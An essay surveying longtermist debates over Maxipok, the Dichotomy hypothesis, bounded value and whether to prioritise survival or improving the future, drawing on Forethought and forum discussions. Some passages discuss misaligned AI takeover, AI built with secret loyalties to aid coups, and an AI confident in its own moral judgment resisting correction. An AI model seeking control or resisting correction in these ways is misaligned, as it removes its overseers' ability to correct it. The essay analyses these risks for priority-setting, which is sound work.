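A commenter on Forethought's summary of the paper objected that Maxipok is a rule of thumb, so a case in which it fails doesn't refute it. The commenter argued that it should be judged by how often it leads to good decisions compared with other rules people might actually follow. Another commenter pointed out that the rule is easy to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent.

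The first commenter also suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy. In this version, if something we could predictably lock in moved us away from the best futures, it would usually leave us with less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had, and so would itself be an existential catastrophe. There are exceptions, such as a universe divided equally between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't, but the weaker form might still be true often enough to guide most decisions.

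### Whether good societies end up in the same place

Bostrom expected two clusters because he thought many sufficiently good civilisations might "over time asymptote to the optimal track." MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve perhaps 90%. They compare this to an object passing a planet, which either escapes or gets pulled in.

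The LessWrong post *Beyond Maxipok* argues in more detail for something close to this. A great future requires many correct decisions, and people are extremely unlikely to make them all by luck. Great futures therefore come about mainly when some decision-making process is reliably good. Such a process would probably get nearly everything right, so great futures would be about equally good and far better than merely fine ones. The few exceptions would mostly be futures in which several groups divide the universe.

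This argument rejects the assumption, in the earlier model of five independent factors, that getting one moral question right makes us no more likely to get the others right. It can work even if good processes reach different conclusions, as long as we would be roughly indifferent between those processes given what we know now.

But the author doesn't conclude that survival is enough. A thoughtful AI that wants paperclips could also keep control forever, as could a dictatorship that reflects carefully but misses what is valuable. So besides avoiding catastrophe, the author recommends making it more likely that the world comes under a form of government that reflects well. Nobody knows exactly what this requires, so the author warns against committing to a particular version yet.

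MacAskill and Assadi reply to the strongest version of convergence by imagining an immortal dictator with no rivals. The dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Cultural evolution might instead push every society towards the same form, good or bad, which would be enough to make Dichotomy true. But a dictator without rivals would face no such pressure, and future people who understood the pressure could coordinate to resist it.

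One commenter on the summary offered a different argument for convergence. If people want to do whatever is right, and are unsure what that is, they should move closer to agreement as they share what they know. Their futures would then resemble one another even if their shared view was wrong. The argument wouldn't work for people with more specific aims. If one person wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows, sharing information gives neither a reason to change. The theorems behind the argument also assume that people have the same prior beliefs, which is doubtful for people who disagree about morality.

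### An upper limit on value

Dichotomy could also be true if value has an upper limit that makes the best futures easy to reach. On one such view, value is a function of everyone's total wellbeing that levels off, such as the hyperbolic tangent. With this function, 2 units of wellbeing score 0.96 and 20 units score almost 1. If common-sense utopia contains 2 units, a society with ten times as much wellbeing is only about 4% better. A civilisation would then score near 0 if it died out soon and near 1 if it did reasonably well.

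An upper limit on value also avoids some strange conclusions about gambling. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with each toss. The expected prize is infinite, so someone who maximises it should pay any price to play. If value has a limit, the chance of an enormous prize eventually stops being worth the price.

For this to support Dichotomy, the limit has to be low enough that most surviving civilisations get close to it. But it can't be so low that the world is close to it already, because then we would have little to gain from a long future. A limit on the value of the whole universe probably makes no practical difference, because our civilisation contributes so little to the total. Such a limit would also make what we should do today depend partly on how well people in ancient societies lived, which seems absurd.

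The harder problem is suffering. MacAskill and Assadi ask us to compare a solar system full of beings in excruciating pain with one that contains ten times as many. Most people wouldn't think a tenfold increase makes a wonderful society anything like ten times better, but they might well think it makes a hell ten times worse. On that view, someone who could replace the smaller hell with a gamble between the larger hell and painless extinction should accept only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10%. (The paper attaches the 10% to the chance of extinction by mistake.)

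A defender of the upper limit can respond in two ways, and both have drawbacks. One is to say that badness has a limit too. But as Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, it could then be right, in a world already near that limit, to add any amount of misery to create a few good things.

The other response is to accept that badness has no limit. Terrible futures could then vary enormously in value, and making one less terrible could be the best thing anyone could do. Survival might even be bad in expectation. There are about 10^22 star systems within reach, so if common-sense utopia around one star is close to the upper limit on value, the worst possible future is over 10^22 times further below zero than the best is above it. A chance of that future greater than about 1 in 10^22 would make extinction preferable, which is the opposite of what Maxipok recommends. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow an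 exception if aliens would settle our region after our extinction and be more likely to create terrible futures.

A reader of Forethought's summary doubted that vast numbers of lives not worth living would ever exist, because people who preferred death could end their lives. He made an exception for suffering created as a threat. Digital workers whose owners don't let them shut themselves down would be another. And to keep the expected value of survival positive, his argument would have to make the worst futures almost inconceivably unlikely. Dichotomy is more secure for someone who can accept a lower limit on value, but futures near that limit would form another cluster, and preventing them would take different work from preventing extinction.

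### Whether the best use of resources is vastly better

Another defence of Dichotomy is that value can grow without limit, but one way of using resources is far better than almost any other. MacAskill and Assadi call the hypothetical best product "valorium". For someone who cares only about pleasure, it might be whatever computer produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. On this view, a civilisation creates an enormously good future if it fills the universe with valorium and achieves almost nothing by comparison if it does anything else.

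To make this precise, they compare the average value of the very best uses of resources with the average value of the other likely uses that do some good. They claim that, for the same resources, these ordinary good uses are worth less than a thousandth as much. The comparison includes only what future civilisations are likely to make, not every possible arrangement of matter.

Some evidence suggests that experiences differ greatly in value. In one survey, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. If every experience on a person's list were twice as intense as the one below it, the first would be about a thousand times as intense as the eleventh. But the question covered only the top two, and people may not be able to judge such ratios.

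Research on perception suggests the opposite. Brightness, loudness and heaviness seem to grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each further increase in the stimulus has to be larger to feel the same. There is some evidence that pleasant feelings follow a similar pattern. Both findings could be true if pleasure levels off within each kind of experience, but some kinds are enormously more pleasant than others. For example, holding a newborn could be many orders of magnitude better than eating ice cream, even if holding twins is less than twice as good as holding one baby.

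MacAskill and Assadi also suggest comparing ten years as good as the best moments of your life with three days of the best possible experience, followed by years that are neither good nor bad. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so anyone who prefers the ten years is treating the best possible experience as less than about 1,200 times as good as the best moments they have known. Intuitively, most people probably prefer the ten years, or at least don't clearly prefer the three days.

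People may be unable to imagine such an experience. Natural selection put little pressure on humans to develop joys as extreme as their pains, because an injury can end all chance of reproducing within minutes, and nothing good that happens in a few minutes helps as much. Minds designed for happiness might be very different. Other theories of wellbeing don't make the question easier, since nobody knows how much better the deepest possible appreciation of beauty could be than the enjoyment of an ordinary sunset.

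MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about the thousandfold gap. In the earlier *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill thought it likely that a few uses of resources would be far better than the rest. These views are compatible because the best uses could be 50 times better than typical ones without being a thousand times better. But even a fiftyfold gap would leave ordinary good futures worth about 0.02, which is enough to affect the ranking of alignment and extinction prevention.

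### Futures that different groups divide

Even a thousandfold gap wouldn't guarantee two clusters, because groups might divide space among themselves. If a group that makes valorium controls 30% of the galaxies and everyone else wastes theirs, the future is worth 0.30. Raising that group's share to 31% adds 0.01 without changing the risk of catastrophe. Individuals may also divide their own resources between selfish and moral uses. If value has an upper limit, a small share might be enough to get close to it, but other groups could still cancel the gain by creating bad things.

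A commenter on the summary argued that division could support Dichotomy instead. If thousands of groups shared the universe, their differences would average out, so most surviving futures would be about equally good. Suppose each group independently has a one-in-ten chance of using its resources perfectly and otherwise wastes them. The value of the future would typically differ from its average of 0.10 by about 0.09 with ten groups, but by only 0.003 with 10,000.

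Maxipok would then work well, as long as nobody could change the one-in-ten chance. But the groups might all depend on AI advisers from the same few developers, or on a single treaty about who may claim which stars. Changing the advisers or the treaty could raise the chance for all of them. If it rose to 11%, surviving futures would cluster around 0.11 instead of 0.1, and the future would be 10% more valuable. Outcomes would also vary more if there were a few large powers instead of thousands of small groups.

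### Uncertainty and the need for a common scale

Nobody knows whether societies converge, whether value has a limit or how much better the best uses of resources are than the rest. MacAskill and Assadi think this uncertainty counts against Dichotomy. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to a theory on which every future is worth 0 or 1, and a 50% chance to one on which futures are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They should then give a 40% chance to the future being worth between 0.1 and 0.9.

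This assumes that a value of 1 means the same thing on both theories. If the best future on the theory with two clusters is a thousand times better than the best future on the other theory, then the other theory's futures are worth between 0 and 0.001 on a shared scale, and Dichotomy is almost true again.

Such a scale is hard to find. A moral theory can rank gambles, and from that ranking we can work out how large one difference in value is compared with another on the same theory. But the ranking doesn't show how a difference on one theory compares with a difference on another. To combine the theories, we have to assume that something is the same size on each of them.

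Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options to show how much this assumption matters. The safety-focused option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best feasible future and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of the best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia.

They give equal weight to the three theories from their earlier illustration. The unlimited theory values common-sense utopia at 0.0001, and the two theories with limits value it at 0.8. The worst future is worth −1 on the unlimited theory and on the theory with limits in both directions, but −10,000 on the theory with only an upper limit.

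The next table compares the two options under four ways of putting the theories on a common scale, with dystopia as the worst feasible future. Each row uses different units, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| What the theories are assumed to agree on | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| The gap between the worst future and extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
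| The gap between the worst future and the best | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Bad things for the two theories without a lower limit, and good things for the two with an upper limit | 167 | 1,667 |

The safety-focused option wins easily if the theories agree on the gap between extinction and the best future, because the theory with only an upper limit then gives dystopia a value of −10,000. It loses on the other three scales. Moorhouse and MacAskill also try variance normalisation, which gives every theory the same spread of values over possible outcomes. The safety-focused option then comes out only slightly ahead.

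Their objection about the size of the universe, described earlier, counts against the first three scales in the table. Variance normalisation has a different problem. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that it can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the alternative according to every theory a person takes seriously.

The method in the last row compares theories that share part of their content. The two theories without a lower limit both count suffering in proportion to its amount, so it is natural to assume they agree on how bad it is. In *Intertheoretic value comparison*, Tarsney (2018) defends a general approach of this kind and argues that theories with common principles can often be compared precisely. Theories with less in common may still be impossible to compare.

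MacAskill and Assadi ask whether Dichotomy would hold on any reasonable scale. An upper limit on value doesn't help, because none of the methods they consider assigns the best future more value under a theory with a low limit than under one without such a limit. An argument from convergence might be that the stakes are higher if there are objective moral truths, and that people would then converge. But people could know the truth and ignore it, as the dictator example shows.

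A vast gap between the best use of resources and the rest is more promising. On some scales, the best future is much better if the gap exists. These include variance normalisation and scales on which all theories agree how bad a small harm is, such as a stubbed toe. On these scales, the possibility of a thousandfold gap could largely determine the result of the calculation, even for someone who thinks such a gap unlikely.

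Even larger gaps would dominate the expected value more. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to a gap of 1,000, a 1% chance to a gap of 100,000 and a 0.1% chance to a gap of 10 billion. These possibilities add 100, 1,000 and 10 million to the expected value of the best use. If the probabilities keep falling more slowly than the gaps grow, the total has no limit, as in the St Petersburg game. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that these scales give too much weight to extreme theories. They add that different groups could still divide the universe, whatever the scale.

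This is a reason to distrust the calculation, but it doesn't show that the gap is small. People who accept longtermism already let very large stakes outweigh low probabilities to some extent, so they need to explain why they wouldn't do so in this case. Dichotomy could therefore still be true, but none of its defences is strong enough to justify following Maxipok without checking the numbers.

### Checking Maxipok against the numbers

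A trajectory project, which improves surviving futures, does more good than a survival project if it raises K by a larger percentage than the survival project raises P. The next table shows how much of the gap between K and 1 a trajectory project must close to match a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival, assuming that chance starts at 80% and catastrophes are worth nothing.

| Average value of surviving futures (K) | Share of the gap a trajectory project must close |
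|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.07% |
| 0.10 | 0.14% |
| 0.50 | 1.25% |
| 0.90 | 11% |
| 0.99 | More than 100% |

If surviving futures are worth 0.99 on average, even making them perfect would add less value than raising the chance of survival by one percentage point. People who share Soares's optimism about aligned superintelligence can therefore follow Maxipok safely. If surviving futures are worth 0.10 on average, closing about 1/700 of the gap between 0.10 and 1 would match that gain in survival. Maxipok is then a good guide only if trajectory work is extremely difficult.

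The rule could also work if everything short of a near-best future is almost worthless. In the running example, takeover, narrow human control and flawed alignment are all worth 0.05 or less, and a near-best future is worth 0.95. These values fall into two clusters, so it is natural to count everything in the lower one as a catastrophe. Maxipok would then recommend whatever makes a near-best future most likely. That includes helping institutions that already control their AI to choose better aims, which most people would call trajectory work.

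But even here the small values matter, because only one in 16 human-run futures is near-best. Moving one percentage point of probability from the lower cluster to a near-best future gains about 0.009, and so does raising the lower cluster's average value by 0.01. Maxipok includes only the first gain. Leaving out the second would be fairly safe if no future in the lower cluster could be worth more than 0.001, since raising the whole cluster from 0 to 0.001 would gain only a tenth as much as moving that point of probability.

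Maxipok can also rank alignment and extinction prevention in the wrong order. Suppose a takeover is worth 0.05 in the running example instead of 0.01. A follower of Maxipok still treats it as a catastrophe and prefers a point of alignment to a point of extinction prevention, since alignment raises the chance of a near-best future by about a fifth more. But in the full calculation, a point of extinction prevention gains 0.00091 and a point of alignment only 0.00049, because this takeover is half as good as the average human-run future.

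## From value at stake to priorities

The gains per point worked out earlier don't account for how much work each point takes. In the worked example, raising the value of flawed alignment by a point gains about three and a half times as much as a point of extinction prevention. But if it also takes ten times as many researchers, those researchers would do more good working to prevent extinction.

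Effective altruists usually estimate the good done by an extra dollar as the product of three factors. Scale is the good done by solving 1% of a problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra dollar increases those resources. A million dollars increases the funding of a field that spends $10 million a year by 10%, but that of a field that spends $1 billion by only 0.1%.

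In Forethought's supplement, MacAskill and Trammell guess that flourishing has about 100 times the scale of survival, is 10 to 100 times more neglected, and is 10 to 100 times less tractable. Multiplying these guesses favours flourishing by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Yet they conclude only that flourishing is at least comparable to survival in priority, a much more cautious conclusion than their guesses imply. They regard tractability as the least certain of the three, and MacAskill calls it the strongest argument against his view.

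They also assume that returns are roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of resources solves the same share of a problem. Suppose a doubling typically solves 10%. For a problem ten times less tractable, a doubling solves 1%, so solving 10% takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. For a problem ten times more tractable, one doubling solves all of it. MacAskill and Trammell infer that problems which seem tractable at all often differ in tractability by at most a factor of about 100.

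At the pessimistic end of their range, flourishing is 100 times less tractable than survival. If survival is a typical problem, the same arithmetic implies that solving a tenth of the flourishing problem would take 100 doublings of the field's budget, which is far more money than exists. The field could still be worth funding while it is small, because its first doublings are cheap. But if its budget grew tenfold, each further dollar would do only a tenth as much good. The guesses therefore support moving the next few researchers more strongly than moving most of the money.

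### Why flourishing is neglected, and whether that helps

People want to avoid dying even if they never think about the far future. The US government values a life at around $10 million when it decides what to spend on safety. At that rate, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that kills them all. MacAskill expects some of this demand to turn into money and political attention as the dangers become clearer, though he doesn't expect anyone to spend such sums.

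Two participants in Tremlett's symposium doubted the figure. Christopher Clay pointed out that governments spend much more per life on air safety than on preventing disease. Tremlett thought officials had designed the figure for far smaller trade-offs. These are good reasons to ignore the trillion dollars, but they don't show that the demand is small.

By contrast, hardly anyone is ready to pay for the good use of distant galaxies, or for making a misaligned AI create a somewhat better future after it has killed us. Few political movements plan for a world in which AI does most of the work, although, as one forum user objected, they all try to steer humanity in a better direction. A familiar problem can also have a neglected part. For example, many people work against autocracy, but very few of them work on preventing military coups carried out with AI.

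Work on a better future may be neglected because it is hard to win support for. Someone who already fears death only has to learn that the risk is high, while someone indifferent to other galaxies has to start caring about them. Some people also have reasons to resist, such as companies that own AI systems and would lose money if those systems had rights. Tyler John took what he called a cynical view, that trajectory changes are long-term power grabs by people with particular values. Powerful people compete hard for power today, so he thought the neglected opportunities were changes that don't shift power until much later.

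Survival work also has more projects that one organisation can complete alone. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment, build bunkers or pay for ultraviolet lamps that sterilise the air, and a company can invest in alignment research. Rules about AI rights or the ownership of stars usually need governments to agree.

On the other side, MacAskill and Trammell give most weight to history. A decade ago, work on AI takeover looked almost hopeless, with few places to donate or work, and they were sceptical of it too. Research then clarified the problem, machine learning advanced, and new organisations put the money and talent to use. Dozens of organisations now work on takeover and engineered pandemics. But this is a small sample, and people seldom discuss fields that looked hopeless and stayed that way.

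They also suggest starting with early versions of later problems, as alignment researchers do by studying current models. Rules for asteroid mining could set precedents for the ownership of stars, and the values developers give today's chatbots could influence the values of later systems. So little work has been done that it would be surprising if every part of the field were equally hard.

### Short timelines

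A new field can take years to produce anything useful, and superintelligence may arrive first. Suppose an established field produces one unit of useful work a year, and a new one produces nothing for three years and then one unit a year. If the important decisions are two years away, the new field contributes nothing in time. If they are five years away, it contributes two units and the established field contributes five. If they are ten years away, it contributes seven and the established field contributes ten.

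MacAskill and Trammell accept the objection. They say that work in the most neglected areas looks comparatively better if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work, is at least three years away. They wrote that in August 2025, and more than one of those three years has already passed.

Timing is especially difficult for problems that arise late. Governments may not take the settlement of other star systems seriously until a few years before it begins, well into an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. By then, AI systems could do far more research than people can now, so much of today's work might be irrelevant. MacAskill and Trammell think some projects would still be worthwhile after discounting their value by 90% to account for this.

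Donors could also wait and then pay for AI systems to do the research. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests buying early access to the best models and the computing power to run them on questions of strategy and philosophy. This could put a lot of money to use quickly, even without an established field of human researchers. But the research would have to be finished before the relevant decisions were made, and someone with power over those decisions would have to trust it.

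### The case for survival first

Michelle Hutchinson concentrates on extinction mainly because the effects of human actions usually fade or are overwhelmed by other events, often within years. She expects even less to remain after centuries or millennia. But avoiding extinction in the next decade seems to matter for as long as humanity's descendants exist. In May 2026, Hutchinson still found it unclear whether preventing extreme concentrations of power was similarly important.

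She did see good reasons for longtermists to have shifted some effort from AI takeover to power concentration. Alignment looks more promising than it did ten years ago, partly because language models understand human requests well. AI has progressed fast enough that governments may not adapt, but gradually enough for ambitious people to see the value of controlling it. She also thought the US federal government respected the separation of powers less than it used to. But she worried that social pressure had influenced her too, since power concentration is easier to discuss with people who find extinction far-fetched.

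That last point complicates another argument for survival, which is that more people support it. Oscar D, a forum user, made this argument to the symposium. It is plausible when people compare slogans, because "Don't let everyone die" is easier to agree with than "improve the long-run trajectory of civilisation", but it is less clear when they compare projects. David Moss said that promoting democracy might appeal to more people than reducing risk from AI, though he added that his team's initial research did not suggest this.

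Moral uncertainty is another reason to prioritise survival. Tremlett was uncomfortable with shaping the future beyond making sure that it exists, because visions of the future that seemed fine a century ago would probably seem bad now. Preventing extinction leaves later generations free to correct our mistakes. MacAskill tries to address this concern by aiming for viatopia, his term for a society that isn't yet ideal but can guide itself towards the best futures. Such a society would keep existential risk very low, leave many futures open and make major decisions thoughtfully.

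His argument also weakens as the risk of doom rises, because he makes it conditional on our being closer to the ceiling on survival than on flourishing. If surviving futures are worth 10% on average, the flourishing problem is 36 times larger than the survival problem when our chance of survival is 80%, nine times larger when it is 50%, and the same size when it is 10%. Greg Colbourn puts our chance at roughly 10% without a moratorium on advanced AI.

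### How a change could last

MacAskill responds to the worry about washing out by arguing that the future may soon become much easier to control. Kings and dictators have lost control of events because they died, their successors wanted different things, or a new technology or foreign army upset their plans. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes how advanced AI could remove each of these obstacles.

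For example, a world government could write a constitution and train an AGI to understand and enforce it. It could store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident or rebel could destroy them all. As the working copies learned and changed, officials could reload the original to check that its successors still enforced the same rules. This would be like judges being able to ask the framers of the US Constitution what they had meant.

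Rulers could also live indefinitely or design the next generation to agree with them. A regime might not need all these abilities at first. A regime secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Space settlement could make divisions of power permanent without any world government. If defending a star system is much easier than conquering it, whoever arrives first can keep it. Oscar D considered the first settlement of other galaxies a likely lock-in for this reason. Hutchinson replied that later, faster probes might overtake the first ones, though she allowed that very rapid technological progress could change this. If later probes can overtake earlier ones, launch order would matter less than which groups still had power and better ships later.

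MacAskill expects uncertainty about the value of the future, measured by its variance, to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than extinction or AI takeover. In the symposium, he said lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction.

Even if he is right, lock-in only makes it possible for an action to last, and we would still have to know which action helps. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that a space treaty written now could block a better one that superintelligent advisers might have helped us write later. Another forum user, Nick Laing, asked for future-focused projects from 20 years ago that still mattered. MacAskill's historical example is the US Constitution, whose liberal values have lasted for about 250 years and could persist much longer if they shape the institutions that govern AI. But the Constitution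 took a revolution and a great deal of luck, and most constitutions have lasted far less time.

In the worked example, trajectory work that improves flawed alignment by one point gains as much as a point of extinction prevention if the improvement has a 28% chance of lasting and adds nothing otherwise. The required chance falls to 14% if successors would recover half of what extinction destroys. These figures assume that both points take the same effort.

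People who doubt that anything but extinction has lasting effects would not prioritise trajectory work. *Beyond Existential Risk* concludes that they should not prioritise alignment either, because an AI takeover would probably leave an AI civilisation in our place. Biosecurity would be a more natural choice for them.

### What later risk does to both kinds of work

The effects of preventing extinction may also not last. If humanity avoids extinction from a pandemic this decade but dies out in another a few decades later, avoiding the first had little effect on the long run. Ben Millwood, replying to Hutchinson, argued that preventing extinction matters enormously only if the risk is high now and will later become permanently low, because otherwise we are only delaying extinction.

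The philosopher David Thorstad has made this point with a simple model. Suppose each century that civilisation survives is worth *v*, and the risk of extinction in every century is *r*. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + ... = v(1 − r) / r

If this century's risk disappeared and later risks stayed the same, the value would rise to *v* / *r*. The gain is exactly *v*, the value of one century, whether the risk is 1% or 20%. People who believe that existential risk is very high therefore can't use that belief alone to show that reducing it has astronomical value. Their argument also requires the risk to fall after a dangerous period, which philosophers call the time of perils.

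The next table applies the model to four patterns of risk. The last two columns show the gain from making every surviving century 1% better, first if the improvement is permanent and then if it has a 5% chance of disappearing each century.

| Risk of extinction | Remove this century's risk | Cut this century's risk by one point | Permanent 1% improvement | 1% improvement that can wash out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
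| 20% in every century | 1v | 0.05v | 0.04v | 0.03v |
| 1% in every century | 1v | 1v | 0.99v | 0.16v |
| 20% this century, then 0.01% | 2,000v | 100v | 80v | 0.15v |
| 20% for eleven centuries, then 0.01% | 216v | 11v | 8.6v | 0.04v |

High risk in later centuries shrinks the gains from survival and from permanent improvements by the same factor. In the third row, a one-point cut in this century's risk gains 100v and a permanent improvement gains 80v. Extending the dangerous period by ten centuries divides both gains by about nine. Thorstad's model therefore gives no reason to prefer one to the other, as long as the improvement is permanent.

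Washing out matters much more when the future is likely to be long. If the risk stays at 20%, a 5% chance of losing the improvement each century reduces its value by only about a fifth, because civilisation probably won't last long anyway. If the risk soon falls to 0.01%, the same rate of loss reduces the improvement's value by a factor of over 500. Hutchinson's argument is therefore strongest if the risk soon becomes very low, which is also the assumption that makes survival most valuable.

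Millwood thought the assumption that the risk will fall might also strengthen the case for trajectory work. People who make it usually expect humans to spread so widely through space that no single disaster can reach them all. The same distances could also protect ideas and institutions from whatever used to erase them. He still thought it reasonable to expect survival to become secure while everything else keeps changing.

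Some trajectory work would also reduce later risks. If better institutions cut the risk from 20% to 10% in every century, including this one, the value of the future would rise from 4v to 9v. That gain of 5v is five times the gain from eliminating this century's risk alone. Nobody knows how to build institutions that reliable, but the comparison suggests that projects with a small effect on risk could be very valuable if the effect lasts.

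### What each valuation recommends

The table matches beliefs about the outcome states with the work they favour, if equal effort produces similar progress.

| Belief | Work that gains most from it |
|---|---|
| A takeover is worth almost nothing, and human-run futures are close to the best. | Preventing takeover |
| A takeover is worth about as much as a human-run future. | Biosecurity, and improving futures whoever runs them |
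| A takeover is much worse than extinction. | Preventing takeover, with less weight on biosecurity |
| Narrow human control is far worse than broad control. | Preventing people from using AI to seize power |
| A takeover is likely, and human-run futures are poor. | Giving AI values that would make even a takeover go better |
| Flawed alignment is likely and falls far short of the best. | Governance of space and digital minds |

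In a comment on Tremlett's announcement of the 2025 debate, Greenblatt ranked four outcomes from best to worst: rule by a human dictator, a human extinction that spares other primates, a lifeless Earth, and misaligned AI takeover. On this ranking, preventing an AI takeover is worthwhile even if a dictator seizes power instead. But anyone who shares Davidson's suspicion that human usurpers would be worse than AI should protect against coups before funding research that makes AI more obedient.

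Forethought describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. Developers could make AI systems loyal to a leader rather than an institution, someone could build a secret loyalty into them, or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves. Possible safeguards include training AI to obey the law and refuse to assist coups, restricting what even senior executives can do with a model, and buying military AI from several suppliers. Alignment researchers already have many of the skills needed for this work.

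The values given to AI matter whether AI takes over or humans stay in control. An AI that cares somewhat about people might take over without violence and leave them a flourishing society on Earth. Under human control, the same AI could give leaders better advice than one that flatters them. It might even carry on a worthwhile civilisation if a pandemic killed all humans.

MacAskill would like AI to want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, rather than follow a fixed moral code. He reasons that an AI with a somewhat mistaken way of thinking about morality can correct its mistakes, whereas an AI with a somewhat mistaken moral code will probably try to preserve that code. But he doubts that companies will build AI that thinks for itself about morality, since they want predictable products that avoid controversial opinions. An AI confident in its own moral judgment might also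 resist people who try to correct it, so work on building such AI can conflict with efforts to prevent takeover.

Biosecurity has some value even for people who expect successors to replace us. A pandemic that kills billions is far more likely than one that kills everyone, and it could destroy democracies or leave survivors less trusting and cooperative. MacAskill thinks the world is more democratic than we would expect if history were rerun, so he considers such damage a serious long-run loss. Whether biosecurity outweighs other trajectory work depends on how fully societies would recover, and Hutchinson's argument gives some reason to expect that they would.

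The governance of space could matter well before anyone reaches another star. The sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so even a race within the solar system could give one country or company lasting dominance. Forethought suggests temporary limits that would start only when the space economy reaches, say, 1% of the size of Earth's. Few people have strong opinions about other star systems yet, so a treaty clause about them might meet little resistance. A questioner in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, however, saw the lack of space treaties as a sign that the field is intractable.

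Early decisions about the rights of digital minds could affect almost everyone who ever lives. Companies may train AI systems not to ask for rights, but granting too many rights too early could make a loss of control more likely. MacAskill says he has no good answer to what a flourishing society of humans and digital minds would look like. For now, he favours discussing economic and political rights as well as welfare. Such discussion is easier to support than any particular law.

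### Projects with several aims, and the timing of a pause

Many projects serve both survival and a better future. Hutchinson's example is protections for whistleblowers at AI companies, who could expose either an unsafe system or a plan to seize power. One of her readers added that a dictator might hand more control to AI to stay in power, which would make an AI takeover more likely. Preventing the dictatorship would then also be alignment work. More thoughtful leaders could reduce several risks at once, and so could AI advisers that help them reason well.

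A slower transition to superintelligence could also help with nearly everything on the list, but people disagree about when to slow down. Wei Dai, who doubts that AI takeover has positive expected value, favours a pause now. Dai has long worried that AI will speed up technology more than it speeds up philosophy, so that people make permanent choices before they understand what they should want. On this view, extra time would be valuable even if alignment succeeds. A commenter on MacAskill's LessWrong post *How to make the future better* similarly feared that competition in a decentralised world could derail philosophical progress.

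MacAskill puts more weight on slowing down later, during the intelligence explosion. If the United States had a large enough lead, it could slow its development then without being overtaken. Leaders might be more willing to slow down by that point, since an economy that doubles every six months would threaten their positions. Better AI could also help people use the extra time. But China and the United States would each be tempted to speed up while the other waited, and software progress is hard for inspectors to detect.

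Each month of a later pause might therefore be more useful, but the pause may never happen. The plan can also require the leading country to move quickly now, which brings the danger closer, and a single leader with a decisive advantage could become an autocracy. MacAskill acknowledges the risk of autocracy and prefers a lead shared among several companies or democratic countries. Someone who gives narrow human control a very low value has more reason to prefer an international slowdown, even a less reliable one. However, an early pause may only postpone the same race if it ends before anyone has made progress on the hard questions.

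### What people say they would prioritise

In the March 2025 debate, forum users placed their pictures on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement with the claim that extra work does more good by reducing the chance of extinction. *Best of* shows the final vote as an image of that scale. The comments are more informative than the votes, because people who wanted the same work done could vote in opposite directions.

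Tremlett (2025), in *Discussion Thread*, collected the voters' reasons. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought risks from AI deserved the most attention, but voted against prioritising work to prevent extinction because AI would usually survive a catastrophe it caused, and the official definition counts surviving AI as survival. William Kiely ignored that definition and voted fairly strongly for extinction work. Colbourn said people could learn little from the votes without knowing each voter's estimate of extinction risk. He predicted that many people on the other side would switch if they believed, as he did, that extinction within five years was more likely than not.

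Several voters who favoured extinction work said their main reason was tractability. One of them, Buck, thought that improving good futures was probably more important but much harder. Others feared that trajectory work would become a contest over whose values win, since 5% more of the universe for utilitarians means 5% less for everyone else. Some on the opposite side doubted that the future would be good at all, often because of how humans treat animals. This doubt became the basis of the forum's next chosen topic. In *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic*, Tremlett (2026) proposed debating whether a world where AI goes well for humans will, by default, go well for other sentient beings.

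MacAskill ran a small survey at the Existential Security Summit in February 2026. He asked people to rank nine areas by where they would assign a highly capable person who could work productively on anything. In the combined ranking, the concentration of human power through AI came first and misaligned AI that seeks power came second. AI's effect on knowledge and decision-making tied for third with governance after AGI. Biological risks such as pandemics came fifth, ahead of the character developers give AI, the rights and welfare of AI systems, acausal trade and, in last place, the governance of space.

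Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that those who chose to respond were probably not typical of the participants. People who attend such a summit also tend to read the same arguments and know one another. If two or three respondents had changed their minds, the order of areas with similar scores could have changed.

Respondents were asked where one more person should go, so the ranking doesn't show how they would divide the whole budget. MacAskill estimated that AI safety was still getting perhaps 10 to 100 times as much money and skilled labour from these communities as work on power concentration. Someone could therefore rank power concentration first and still want most existing alignment researchers to keep working on alignment.
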